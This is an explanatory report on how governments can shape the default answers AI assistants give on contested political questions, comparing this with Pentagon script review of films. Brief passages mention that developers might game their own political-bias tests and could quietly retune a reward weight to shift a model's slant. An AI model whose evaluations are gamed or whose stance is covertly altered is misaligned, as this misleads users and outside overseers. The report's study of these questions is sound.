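# Government leverage over the default narratives of commercial AI assistants

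## What is a default narrative, and how can a government influence one?

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek, that answers users' questions and carries out tasks for them. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text how to predict and produce text. People often ask assistants about matters on which governments, parties or historians disagree, often without saying which view they want to hear. The account an assistant gives in such a case is its default narrative. Governments can influence it by licensing AI services, setting terms when they buy them, threatening penalties and publishing text on the web. States have struck comparable bargains over older media. Some film studios, for instance, accepted script approval, under which a state body read the script and could require changes before it gave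 help, money or permission.

### One question and its possible answers

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports how GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "does china violate human rights?", one of the questions in a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. The model began with "Yes". It then said that the United Nations, international human rights organisations, journalists, academic researchers and several governments had documented the violations extensively, and turned to the main areas of abuse. The order matters because a user who reads only the opening lines comes away with a verdict and a list of authorities for it, without learning that Beijing rejects the charge. Another answer could open with the Chinese government's position, set accusation and rebuttal side by side, or decline to discuss the subject.

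Some models do decline to answer. In August 2026 the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a think tank in Tokyo, put 15 questions about disputes between Japan and China to nine models. It asked each question ten times in Japanese, English and Chinese, and told the models to reply only yes or no. Most answered in all three languages that serious human rights abuses exist in Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region that is home to the Uyghurs. Kimi, another Chinese model, answered "no" nine times out of ten in Chinese and refused every time in Japanese and English, according to 陳 (2026), in *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中*, a Taiwanese news report on the study. The yes-or-no format leaves out most of what an ordinary answer would contain, so the results show only verdicts and refusals. Even so, a Chinese speaker and an English speaker who asked Kimi the same question would have received different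 responses without asking for a slant.

A default narrative is the account of a contested matter that an assistant gives when the user has not asked for a particular view, including what it leaves out or declines to discuss. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an assistant can influence a reader. It can supply a stance by supporting, opposing or balancing a proposition. It can frame the matter, for example by discussing tougher sentences in terms of victims or in terms of inequality. It can also cooperate with some requests and refuse others, which changes the kinds of text users can obtain.

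Many political questions have no single correct answer, so an assistant must include some arguments and leave out others, as ETtoday's *ChatGPT、Gemini會影響你的政治判斷？* (2026) notes in reporting on a *Washington Post* test of six assistants. In that test, more than 90% of Gemini's answers presented differing positions, while about 80% of ChatGPT's leaned towards left-wing arguments. A balanced answer is also a default that somebody chose. It treats the question as open, and on some questions the parties disagree about whether it is.

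### What a default narrative is not

A default narrative can be slanted even if it contains no factual errors. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested AI tools with queries based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but AI summaries above search results did worse. Testers can check such answers against the facts, but some answers are judgements that can't be checked this way. Grok's default narrative on one such question changed overnight in July 2025. When a user of the social network X asked it to name "the biggest threat to Western civilization", Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised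 a fix. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, an analysis from the US think tank Brookings, reports that the version he released the next day named birth rates too low to replace the population.

Answers that users ask to be one-sided are a separate case from default narratives. Bruinsma and colleagues tested six models before the Swedish election of September 2026 by combining 107 policy propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief. Each combination had three versions, which were neutral, asked for the case in favour, or asked for the case against. The models differed considerably on neutral prompts. OpenAI's model mostly produced balanced text on 77 of the 107 propositions, while Grok mostly produced text that gave only the supporting side on 50. When the prompt asked for the case against, every model complied at least 97% of the time on average.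 The models therefore differed mainly in what they wrote when the user didn't ask for a particular side, and one clear instruction was usually enough to override those differences.

The line between the two is blurred, however. One of the neutral prompts in the Swedish study asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already favors one side, and Bruinsma and colleagues caution that the wording of the propositions may explain part of the pattern. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured the effect of wording directly. Replacing one politically loaded term with its rival, without changing the substance of the question, moved the models' answers by an average of 0.88 points on the study's scale of political stance. Building an assumption into the question moved them by 1.22 points. For some models, changing a term was enough to reverse the side they supported.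 A test of default answers therefore has to use wording that steers the model as little as possible, though many real questions are not worded that way.

Deliberate persuasion aims to change people's views in a chosen direction. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), for example, describes one chatbot built to push participants' views up and another built to push them down. A default narrative may arise without any such aim, as a by-product of the text a model learned from or of a safety rule written for another purpose. Experiments on readers are needed to determine whether it still changes what people believe.

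### How an assistant is made

The developer, the company that trains the model and decides how it behaves by default, controls most of the stages of building an assistant. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict how each passage continues. It picks up facts, habitual phrases and the usual associations with a name or an event. In post-training, the developer teaches the model how to answer by showing it example answers, having people or other models rate its replies, and adjusting it towards the replies that score well. Many developers also write down the conduct they want in a behaviour specification, which some call a model spec or a constitution. In the finished product, a system prompt gives the model instructions that the user usually does not see, retrieval fetches documents from the web while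 it answers, and an output filter can block or replace a reply before the user sees it.

An experiment in *Nature* shows that training text alone can change a model's answer. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Llama 2 13b, a Meta model whose parameters researchers can download and alter. When they asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, it answered yes. They then continued its pretraining on 64,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, followed by standard post-training in English. The altered model answered that China is not an autocratic country and called it a democracy. A third version, trained on the same number of ordinary Chinese web documents instead, still called China an autocratic state, so Chinese text as such did not reverse the answer.

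The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the experiment exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a model is influenced more by documents it was trained on recently. The model they used was also small by current standards, and its original training included little Chinese text.

### The four levers

A lever, in the sense used here, is a means by which a government can influence default answers. Four are in use.

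A state that requires a license to offer an AI assistant to the public can set conditions on what the assistant says. Ozerov notes that AI companies in China, for example, work under content safety regulations, some of which cover political topics.

A government can use its purchasing contracts to set conditions on the AI models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that limits federal agencies to buying LLMs that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order binds the agencies, so a developer that does not sell to them can ignore it.

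A government can threaten to penalize developers by investigating them, excluding them from a market or from public contracts, or having officials attack them publicly. According to Brookings, the White House has kept pressing companies to bring their products closer to conservative beliefs, and critics accuse leading AI companies of changing their policies to avoid scrutiny from regulators. A threat need not name a particular answer, because a developer that fears an investigation can work out which answers are likely to attract one.

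Through information supply, a government fills the web with state text that ends up in training data and search results. Waight and colleagues compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, and found close matches in about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of its Chinese-language part. The state does not have to approach the developer, and it may not even have models in mind. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence LLMs in the past. Governments also affect supply by letting AI systems read their websites or blocking them. The Japanese study found that eight Japanese government websites, including those of the foreign and defence ministries, block AI systems from fetching their pages to answer a question, while the website of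 China's foreign ministry allows it.

More than one of these levers can affect the same model. A Chinese developer needs permission to operate and also trains on Chinese text that the state has shaped, so a pro-government answer from its assistant could result from regulation, training data, or both. If a rule lapsed, the developer could soon remove a filter it had installed to satisfy the regulator, but tendencies the model acquired in pretraining would remain.

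### What each side has to trade

Three of the levers involve a relationship in which a state and a developer each have something the other wants. The state can award contracts, grant or withhold entry to a market, and create or remove legal risk for a company. Its use of a product also lends the product prestige, because other customers take official use as a sign that the product is safe to buy.

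ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from the 900 million the company had announced in February. By early December more than 100 million of them were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. Many of them use it to look things up. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT, said in an interview summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) that its volume of search-like queries had reached about 20% of Google's. OpenAI chose the definition of a search-like query, and most such queries presumably concern health, money or shopping rather than contested politics. Still, if even a small share of them concern a war, an election or a disputed territory, a change in OpenAI's defaults would reach more readers than most newspapers have.

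According to ETtoday, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all told the *Washington Post* that they aim for political even-handedness. A developer that has publicly promised this would find it awkward to announce that it had changed an answer to please a ministry. It therefore has a reason to refuse such a request, and an equally good reason to keep quiet if it agrees.

### What the evidence has to establish

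Two questions apply to each lever discussed below: did it change the assistant's answers, and could anyone outside the government and the company tell?

Measuring slant does not settle the first of these. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier version of Kimi, and found that its answers matched about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The Japanese study found that 33.8% of answers across its nine models agreed with the Chinese government's official view when the question was in Chinese, against 16.8% in Japanese. Its author warned that this does not show that China set out to influence the models. Comparisons between developers under the same government are also inconclusive. GLM-5.3 Flash affirmed human rights violations and Kimi denied them in Chinese, although both come from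 Chinese companies (the two tests worded the question differently). Answers can also change over time without government involvement. Grok's answer about Western civilisation changed because its owner disliked it. Showing that a lever had an effect requires answers from before and after it was applied, or from otherwise similar models with and without it, and some reason to rule out other explanations.

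Whether an outsider could detect a government's influence depends on what the developer discloses. Developers of commercial models do not publish their full training data, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media and checked whether the models could finish them. The models finished between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included this text but does not show how it got there. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own tests of political bias, but Brookings complains that the companies disclose too little for others to judge how the tests were made or whether a developer could game them. Anyone with an account can see a model's answers, but a contract clause, a telephone call from an official and a change in the mix of training text could all produce the same answer.

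## How did governments bargain over film scripts?

Film-makers who want to shoot aboard a warship or on an air base need the military's permission, and since at least the 1960s the US military has read their scripts before giving it. The terms are public. The Department of Defense's internal instruction *DoD Assistance to Non-Government, Entertainment-Oriented Media Productions* (2015) sets them out for Pentagon officials, and a federal regulation, Part 238 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats them for producers. Researchers have also obtained officials' notes on individual films, so outsiders can compare the written rules with what officials did, which they can seldom do with AI developers.

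### From request to release

The bargaining can begin before there is a script. The instruction allows the military services to answer writers' research questions, introduce them to experts and suggest how to develop a script that might qualify for help, although they can't promise anything at this stage. The producer then submits a completed script, or an outline for a documentary, with a list of the ships, aircraft, people and locations it wants to use.

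The Pentagon's public affairs office coordinates the review, and every service that appears in the script takes part. Helping the production must benefit the department or serve the nation's best interest. Under the instruction, it serves the nation if the production presents a "reasonably realistic depiction of the Military Services and the DoD", is likely to add to public understanding of the military, or "may benefit Military Service recruiting and retention programs". An unrealistic film that might attract recruits can therefore qualify. If a script falls short, the office may suggest changes "that might resolve problems that would prevent DoD assistance". It cannot order a rewrite, but it hardly needs to, because the producer knows the department will not help if the problems remain.

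eCFR's *§ 238.5 Responsibilities*, as it stood in early June 2026, made the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Public Affairs the "sole authority" for approving help, so the same official judges whether a script is realistic and runs the department's public relations. That official may commit the department only if the script qualifies and the support is feasible. For feature films and television drama, a studio, network or similar company must also have agreed to show the production, and the producer must be able to finish it. A documentary maker has to show only a clear capability to finish. The distribution condition keeps the department from supporting films that nobody will see, but it also favours established companies over beginners.

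If the official approves, the two sides sign a production assistance agreement. It identifies the approved script by date, and the company must get the department's consent before changing any military depiction in that version, in picture or sound. By its own terms, the agreement is a statement of intent and not a contract. If the company breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within 72 hours of written notice, the department can permanently withdraw its help. The company can appeal only to the Pentagon's director of entertainment media, who also coordinates the help.

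A project officer then follows the production. Under the sample agreement, this officer or a deputy attends every day that the crew films scenes portraying the military, and the company supplies earphones so the officer can hear military dialogue as the crew records it. The officer can accept minor departures from the script, must refer larger ones to the Pentagon, and can suspend help while the two sides argue.

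The company must also show the department a rough cut while there is still time to change it. Officials check that the military scenes match the agreed script, that nothing discloses classified or sensitive information, and that the film respects the privacy of military personnel. If they find a problem, the company has to remove the material. The department can therefore have a scene removed for departing from the agreed script, even if it reveals no secret. Another official screening, normally in Washington, takes place before the film's public release.

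The producer pays the extra costs that filming causes, such as fuel, maintenance, travel, civilian overtime and damaged equipment. The department does not charge for training that would have happened anyway, and it ordinarily asks no rent for buildings or equipment. Officials have some room in deciding what counts as training. Philip Strub, who had handled feature films for the Pentagon since 1989, gave an example in the winter 2015–16 issue of *On Patrol*, a magazine for service members. On the set of a 1990s television film, he watched National Guard helicopters take off and land repeatedly and doubted that the crews were learning anything. Their officer told him that they had had more training that morning than in a week at their base.

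Prices for some of this help are public. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that the makers of *Top Gun: Maverick* paid the Navy up to $11,374 an hour for flights in its F/A-18 fighters. That figure is what the flying cost the Navy, but the help was worth more to a producer who could not hire such an aircraft elsewhere. The producer's saving depends on what models, computer graphics or a foreign air force would have cost. The department also keeps some control over footage shot with its help, because nobody may reuse it in another production without the department's approval.

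### What changed between 1964 and 2026

Most of this procedure is more than sixty years old. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for DoD Assistance on Production of Non-Government Motion Pictures* (1964) required a producer to state "the identifiable benefits for the DoD" and submit four copies of the script. The department committed to assisting only after it approved the script and the list of requirements, and only if the producer had arranged distribution or could show that they were able to complete the work. A project officer made sure the production followed the approved script, officials in Washington reviewed the finished film before release, and producers needed permission to reuse the footage.

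In 1964 the department could choose whether to assign a project officer, whereas the 2015 instruction provides for one on every approved production and covers electronic games as well as films and television. The 1964 text also had a rule that the later one lacks. If two companies proposed films on the same specific subject, the department would not consider the second while the first was making satisfactory progress. A studio could reserve a particular military action in this way, but not a general background such as the infantry or the submarine service.

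The Department of Defense proposed the latest revision in July 2024, in *DoD Assistance to Non-Government, Entertainment-Oriented Media Productions* (2024). The final rule, the Federal Register's *DoD Assistance to Non-Government, Entertainment-Oriented Media Productions* (2026), took effect on 9 July 2026. Its main purpose was to bar help for productions that accept censorship from China, but it also strengthened the department's position in disputes. Under the 2015 sample agreement, a company that broke the terms could lose the use of military resources. Under the new sample, the department can also revoke the company's permission to use pictures and recordings of service members and equipment, and can refuse its future requests, so a studio that regularly makes military films now has more at stake in a dispute over any one of them.

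The department receives about 200 requests a year and supports about 100 projects, of which an average of only seven are feature films. Most of the rest are documentaries and unscripted programmes, and officials rarely refuse documentaries. David Evans, who handled them alongside Strub, had approved 115 of nearly 120 requests so far that year when Quigley interviewed the two men. The high approval rate could mean that the office is lenient, or that producers know what it will accept and don't ask for anything else.

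### Films that changed, and films that went without help

Strub told Quigley about two changes to well-known films. The makers of *Transformers* wanted to shoot on air bases, but the Air Force had little interest in hosting a film about the Army. Strub suggested adding one airman to the film's Army unit, and the film-makers got their bases after they agreed. In an *Iron Man* film, Strub objected to a line in which one officer told another that people would kill themselves for such opportunities. The director disliked Strub's alternatives. They were still arguing in front of about 200 people on the flight line at Edwards Air Force Base when the director angrily proposed that people would "walk over hot coals" instead, which Strub accepted at once.

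Neither change much altered what a viewer would think of the military, and both accounts come from the official who asked for the changes. The office's own notes describe more significant negotiations over *Tears of the Sun*, a 2003 film about a Navy SEAL team on a rescue mission in Africa. The negotiations were long and mostly concerned realism, both within the team and in its dealings with its superiors. But the office also wanted to keep the film from showing the US government as complicit in conspiracies abroad. After the changes, it approved filming with Navy helicopters in Hawaii. Realism was a published criterion, but the aim of keeping out conspiracies concerns the conduct of the government as a whole, and a negotiator could defend it as accuracy only by assuming that the government does not take part in them.

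The Pentagon declined to help make *The Avengers* (2012) because it and the filmmakers could not agree on whether the armed forces in the story oversaw S.H.I.E.L.D., a fictional international organisation with immense power, or took orders from it. The film went ahead without help and became one of the most commercially successful ever made, so a studio with a large budget and good computer graphics can manage without the Pentagon.

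*Terminator 3* is harder to classify. Its makers asked to film for one day at Edwards Air Force Base, and according to the office's notes, officials approved the request in July 2002 after minor script changes. The approved script included an Air Force general, a kindly father who unwittingly helps machines take over the world. The director then rewrote him as an unpleasant figure, and the office withdrew its support. The finished film nevertheless went back to the kindly general, which the official who wrote the notes found ironic. Anyone who compared only the approved script with the finished film would conclude that the Pentagon had got its way, without knowing that its help had ended before the film reached that form.

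*Documents expose how Hollywood promotes war on behalf of the Pentagon*, by Tom Secker, an independent researcher, and Matthew Alford, a scholar of film and politics at the University of Bath, makes the more serious claim that the government can prevent films too critical of the Pentagon from being made. A possible example is *Fields of Fire*, which the novelist and former Marine James Webb hoped to adapt from his own book and film in Vietnam. The office declined to help in the 1990s because the script contained numerous negative portrayals, and the project stalled. According to the notes, Webb submitted a revised script in 1999, which passed an informal review, and in January 2000 the Pentagon was still waiting for production to begin. The film was never made. The refusal may have delayed the film by years and perhaps lost it its financing, but films collapse for many reasons, and the notes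 do not show that this one collapsed for lack of military help.

### What records requests revealed

Cinema audiences learn very little about this bargaining. Companies that receive help agree to use their best efforts to thank the Department of Defense in the closing titles, but the credit does not mention what the department asked them to change. The details of *Tears of the Sun*, *Terminator 3* and *Fields of Fire* come from a database kept by the Pentagon's film office. Secker and Alford obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, which allows anyone to request records from US federal agencies. Each entry gives a title, a production company, dates, an outcome such as "approved" or "denied", and usually some remarks. The entries cover productions from at least the early 1930s to the late 2000s.

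The remarks are the valuable part because officials evidently wrote them for one another. The officials repeatedly judge scripts by whether the military comes across positively, a word that the published criteria do not use. In one entry, an official welcomes a 2001 episode of the television drama *JAG* because it showed how the Osprey, an aircraft with a controversial safety record, could acquire an undeservedly bad image, and adds that Marine Corps leaders were pleased with it. Another entry concerns the 2008 remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, for which a writers' strike had ruled out the customary rewriting of pages, so officials settled their concerns on the set instead. The official's description of rewriting as customary is better evidence of how the office works than any single altered line, because it shows that rewriting was routine.

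The database also helped to establish the scale of the arrangement. The University of Bath's *US government influence on films and television* reports that US security bodies have worked on more than 800 films and 1,000 television shows. Secker and Alford write in their article that the government has "influenced" over 1,800 productions. The records support "worked on" much better than "influenced". For *Last Action Hero*, a 1993 comedy, the military's contribution was to let the makers put an advertising balloon on top of a recruiting station in Times Square. Some entries describe films whose makers never asked for anything, or films for which the office no longer has a file and has guessed the date.

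Counting entries can also understate influence. The entry for *Transformers* lists the bases, aircraft and extras that the production used but omits the airman whom Strub persuaded the makers to add. The database does not contain successive drafts of the scripts, so a researcher who wants to know what a film lost has to find them elsewhere or rely on the description of an official who thought the change was an improvement. The database also has no record of changes that writers made before submitting anything, because they knew what the office would object to.

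It is also hard to generalise from records of Pentagon help to cinema as a whole, because the Pentagon helps films that it likes. Those films would probably have been friendlier to the military than average even without official involvement. Secker and Alford acknowledge in *How Does Cinema War Propaganda Really Work?* that many productions were militaristic from conception, before the government took part. They call it a simplification to hold the government responsible for making films more militaristic, and false to say that Hollywood produces no dissenting films. In an earlier article, *Why are the Pentagon and the CIA in Hollywood?* (2017), they also doubt that anyone can reach an objective view of a film's ideology. Counting negotiated scripts avoids that difficulty, but working out what the negotiation did to a film still requires judgement.

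Public access to such records is not guaranteed either. The 2026 rule directs officials to consider the legal exemptions before releasing files on film companies, since these may contain confidential commercial information. The new sample agreement states that it and related records may become public. Both the studio and the department have reasons to keep them private, and the exemption for commercial information gives the department a lawful way to protect both interests.

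### The Pentagon's defence

The Pentagon's main reply is that nobody has to take part. If the two sides cannot agree on a script, Strub told Quigley, "filmmakers are free to press on without military assistance, and they often do". *The Avengers* is one example. The United States has no general system of film licensing, so a studio that turns the Pentagon down can still show its film in cinemas across the country. Strub added that officials do not set out to undermine anyone's art, and that film-makers often like a suggestion because it improves the film.

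Some producers can refuse more easily than others, though. The 2015 instruction permits the department to lend its assets when similar civilian ones "are not reasonably available", so the help consists largely of things a producer can't readily get elsewhere. A superhero film can use a computer-generated aircraft carrier, but a low-budget drama set aboard one may have to use the Navy's carrier or tell a different story. Quigley says access is the main reason a director would adjust a script.

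Defenders of the arrangement add that taxpayers should not have to subsidise an inaccurate portrayal of their own armed forces. This argument works against anyone who thinks film-makers are entitled to borrow military equipment, but it fits the actual terms less well. According to the Federal Register, the department told a person who commented on its new rule that it allocates no funds to entertainment projects and that its help comes at no additional cost. If so, little public money is at stake, and the subsidy consists of access. Accuracy is not a good description of the department's test either. Strub said that what counts as realistic depends on the film, which is how a story about giant robots can pass. According to Quigley, the department does not support scripts that portray the military or its chain of command negatively, even though such portrayals may be accurate.

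The Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency also describe their role in film-making as small, passive and concerned with technical detail. Secker and Alford dispute this in a peer-reviewed article, *New Evidence for the Surprisingly Significant Propaganda Role*. According to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth's Michael Bay Film Pitch Reportedly Included Classified Details* (2026), which relies on a source who spoke to CNN, the US defence secretary and an adviser pitched a film about the rescue of American airmen in Iran to Michael Bay, the director of *Transformers*. If the account is right, the department sought out a film-maker rather than waiting for a script. Whether films made this way change what audiences believe is a separate question. Strub said nobody had found firm evidence even for the popular belief that *Top Gun* raised recruitment.

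### Export licences, advertising credits and a foreign market

During the Second World War, the US government's leverage over film studios came partly from its power to license films for export. The Office of War Information (OWI), which President Roosevelt created in June 1942 to manage wartime publicity, opened a Hollywood office and gave the studios a manual that asked them to consider whether each picture would help to win the war. *Hollywood Goes to War* (1987), by the historians Clayton Koppes and Gregory Black, draws on the agency's files to describe how its reviewers read scripts, requested changes and sometimes drafted dialogue themselves. Studios submitted their scripts voluntarily, and Paramount was notably reluctant. The OWI could not ban a film, but a separate agency, the Office of Censorship, decided which films could leave the country. The studios needed foreign sales, so an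 unfavourable OWI review could cost studios money once the censors began to take notice of it. Congress cut most of the OWI's domestic budget in 1943, but the script reviews continued under its overseas branch, which had more reason to be concerned with exports.

In the late 1990s the White House drug-policy office used advertising time to influence television programmes. Congress had funded a large anti-drug advertising campaign on condition that broadcasters match every advertisement the government bought with free time of equal value. Networks disliked giving away time they could sell, so the office let them meet part of the obligation with programmes that carried an anti-drug message, and assigned a monetary value to each suitable episode. In January 2000 the journalist Daniel Forbes revealed in the online magazine *Salon* that the office had reviewed some scripts before broadcast and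 that popular dramas and comedies had earned credits towards the networks' obligation. Reports at the time valued the advertising time the networks recovered at more than $20 million. The office then said it would assess programmes only after they aired. At the end of that year the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, concluded that viewers should have been told of the sponsorship.

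The drug-policy credits were less visible to the public than the Pentagon's help. A producer who borrows a helicopter has an obvious reason to deal with the military, and viewers see the helicopter on screen. Viewers could not see the credit a network earned for a storyline, and the network's writers might have produced the storyline anyway. The public learned of the credits because a reporter investigated.

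China bargains with access to its cinemas. Every film released there needs a permit from Chinese regulators, and censorship is pervasive, according to press reports cited in the Federal Register. Some studios have made changes before any regulator saw the film. In March 2011 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that MGM was altering its remake of *Red Dawn*, in which Chinese troops invade the United States. Technicians were digitally replacing Chinese flags and insignia to make most of the invaders North Korean, because potential distributors feared for their business in China. China's influence came from what companies expected its government to dislike, and it also affected the version American audiences saw.

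Congress responded with section 1257 of the defence authorisation act for the 2023 fiscal year. It bars the Pentagon from helping a production that has complied, or is likely to comply, with a demand from the Chinese government or Communist Party to censor its content in a material way that advances China's national interest. Under the 2026 rule, a producer must certify that the production has not complied with such a demand and is not likely to. The project officer continues to assess the risk during production and can use verifiable information from other sources. The department expects the change to reduce requests for help from about 200 a year to 195, mainly among expensive feature films whose makers want the option of a Chinese release.

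The rule drew five public comments, all broadly in favour, but one commenter worried that it gave the department too much discretion and could deter any film that showed China favourably. The commenter proposed a narrower rule under which producers would promise to refuse Chinese demands and repay the value of the department's help if they broke the promise. The department kept its text, arguing that a project also had to satisfy several other requirements. That does not really answer the objection, because the other requirements are also judgements about content made by the same office. The final version also omits the Department of Defense's assurance in its 2024 proposal that the rule does not prevent a production from being distributed in China.

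The certificate also concerns only compliance with a "demand", so a studio that removes Chinese villains on its own initiative, as MGM did, could apparently sign it truthfully. If China does make a demand, the agreement requires the company to report it to the project officer immediately and in writing, including its terms and whether the production has complied or is likely to. Few rules anywhere require a company to document a government's request to change a story. Under this one, the report goes to another government's public affairs staff, who make the initial decision on whether anyone else may read it.

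## Where in an AI assistant are its default answers set?

An AI assistant composes each answer when the user asks, so officials can't mark it up in advance as the Pentagon can with a script. Its likely answer depends on six parts of the system: the pretraining data, post-training, the behaviour specification, the system prompt, retrieval and the output filter. A government that wants a different answer has to change at least one of them or persuade the developer to, and some are much easier to change unnoticed than others.

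### Pretraining data

In pretraining, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to produce the text that actually comes next in each passage. If most passages about rent control criticise it, the model becomes more likely than not to criticise it too, even if nobody at the company has a view on rent control or has looked at those passages.

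Few developers publish their training text, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines three model families whose training data are open. The researchers took between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets and used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the four pretraining datasets, an average of 5.4% of documents leaned left or right, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. On news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier correctly labelled 75% of the right-leaning items but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

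The researchers then compared the text with the models' opinions. They took 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and repeating runs. They used the answers to score each model's support for eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter migration rules, on a scale from −1 to 1. They scored the documents on the same scale by subtracting the number opposed from the number in favour and dividing by the total, so 75 documents in favour and 25 against would give 0.5. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. For one model, Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

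The average is weaker evidence than it appears, because each correlation rests on only eight policies. The pretraining datasets also closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match a dataset it was never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown an association, not a cause. The Llama experiment with Chinese state media is better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the training text and the answer changed.

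A developer controls this stage by choosing and filtering the text, although filtering may have less effect than expected. The four datasets were curated differently but leaned the same way on the eight policies, differing mainly in how strongly. Outsiders can also affect the mix by publishing a lot of text. Training a large model from scratch takes months and a lot of computing power, while continuing to train an existing model takes less of both. Either way, the tendency carries over into every product built on the model, and users cannot trace it to particular documents.

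### Post-training

After training a model on example conversations, developers often collect ratings as comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Many use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. A common formula links the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers A = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

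If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the assistant towards high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the idealised result:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

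The developer sets β, which determines how strongly the reward counts. Suppose A and B were the only possible answers and started out equally likely. With β at 3, A's one-point advantage would make it about 20 times as likely as B. A would become the default answer, given about 95% of the time, even though a quarter of the raters' choices favored B. Pretraining still matters, because an answer that the original model almost never produced would remain rare unless its reward was very high.

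The post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined contained less political content than the pretraining data, but that content was more one-sided. About 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to one in the example conversations and 4.5 to one in the comparisons. OLMo 3, the model trained on this data, already leaned in the same directions before post-training, which mostly made its positions firmer. Only this model family had open data for every training stage, so other developers' models may have developed differently.

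The raters' own politics may not fully explain the slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained small reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of scientific, encyclopaedic and everyday facts, after removing the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation.

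The researchers checked whether simple word patterns, such as more frequent negation in false statements, could explain the result. They found little sign of this in three of the four datasets, and the cause remained unknown. An OpenAI model had written the political statements, so one side's statements may have been better written or closer to what models usually produce.

Later work suggests that "left-leaning" is too simple a description. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven openly available reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The scores most closely matched the answers of people from the South who had less formal education, and matched those of people at the ideological extremes less well. Survey questions about family life and science measure something different from pairs of partisan statements, so both results can be right.

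Christian and colleagues found another source of slant in reward models, which developers usually build from pretrained models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. In the team's own experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to substantially narrow the gap between Gemma and Llama, and that many did not close the gap with a third model, Qwen. These differences concern values, not party politics, and neither study repeated the 2024 test on newer models. But the results show that a developer can hire a balanced group of raters and still end up with a reward model whose scores reflect preferences the raters did not supply.

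Rules written for other purposes may also produce slant. A model trained to avoid hateful text could learn to avoid ordinary conservative opinion too if the two often appear together, though this is conjecture. A developer serving many countries may also settle on answers that seem moderate in most of them. An answer that takes public health insurance for granted would be unremarkable in Britain, but many Americans would consider it left-wing.

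A deliberate change at this stage can be very small. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a method in which the reward combines separate scores for different qualities of an answer. The method changes the weight on one quality, selects answers using the new weights and trains the model on them. The paper applies it to 2,000 political questions, with answers rated from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). A developer using such a method could respond to political pressure by changing one number and retraining the model, which would take perhaps days or weeks. The evidence would be internal records and a new model version that also differed from the old one in many other ways.

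### The behaviour specification

A behaviour specification affects answers mainly through post-training, when the developer uses it to write examples and judge replies. Editing the document does not by itself change a model already in use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually writes its specification for the behaviour it wants up to three months ahead, and that its current models do not fully follow it. Training can lag behind the text or teach something the company did not intend.

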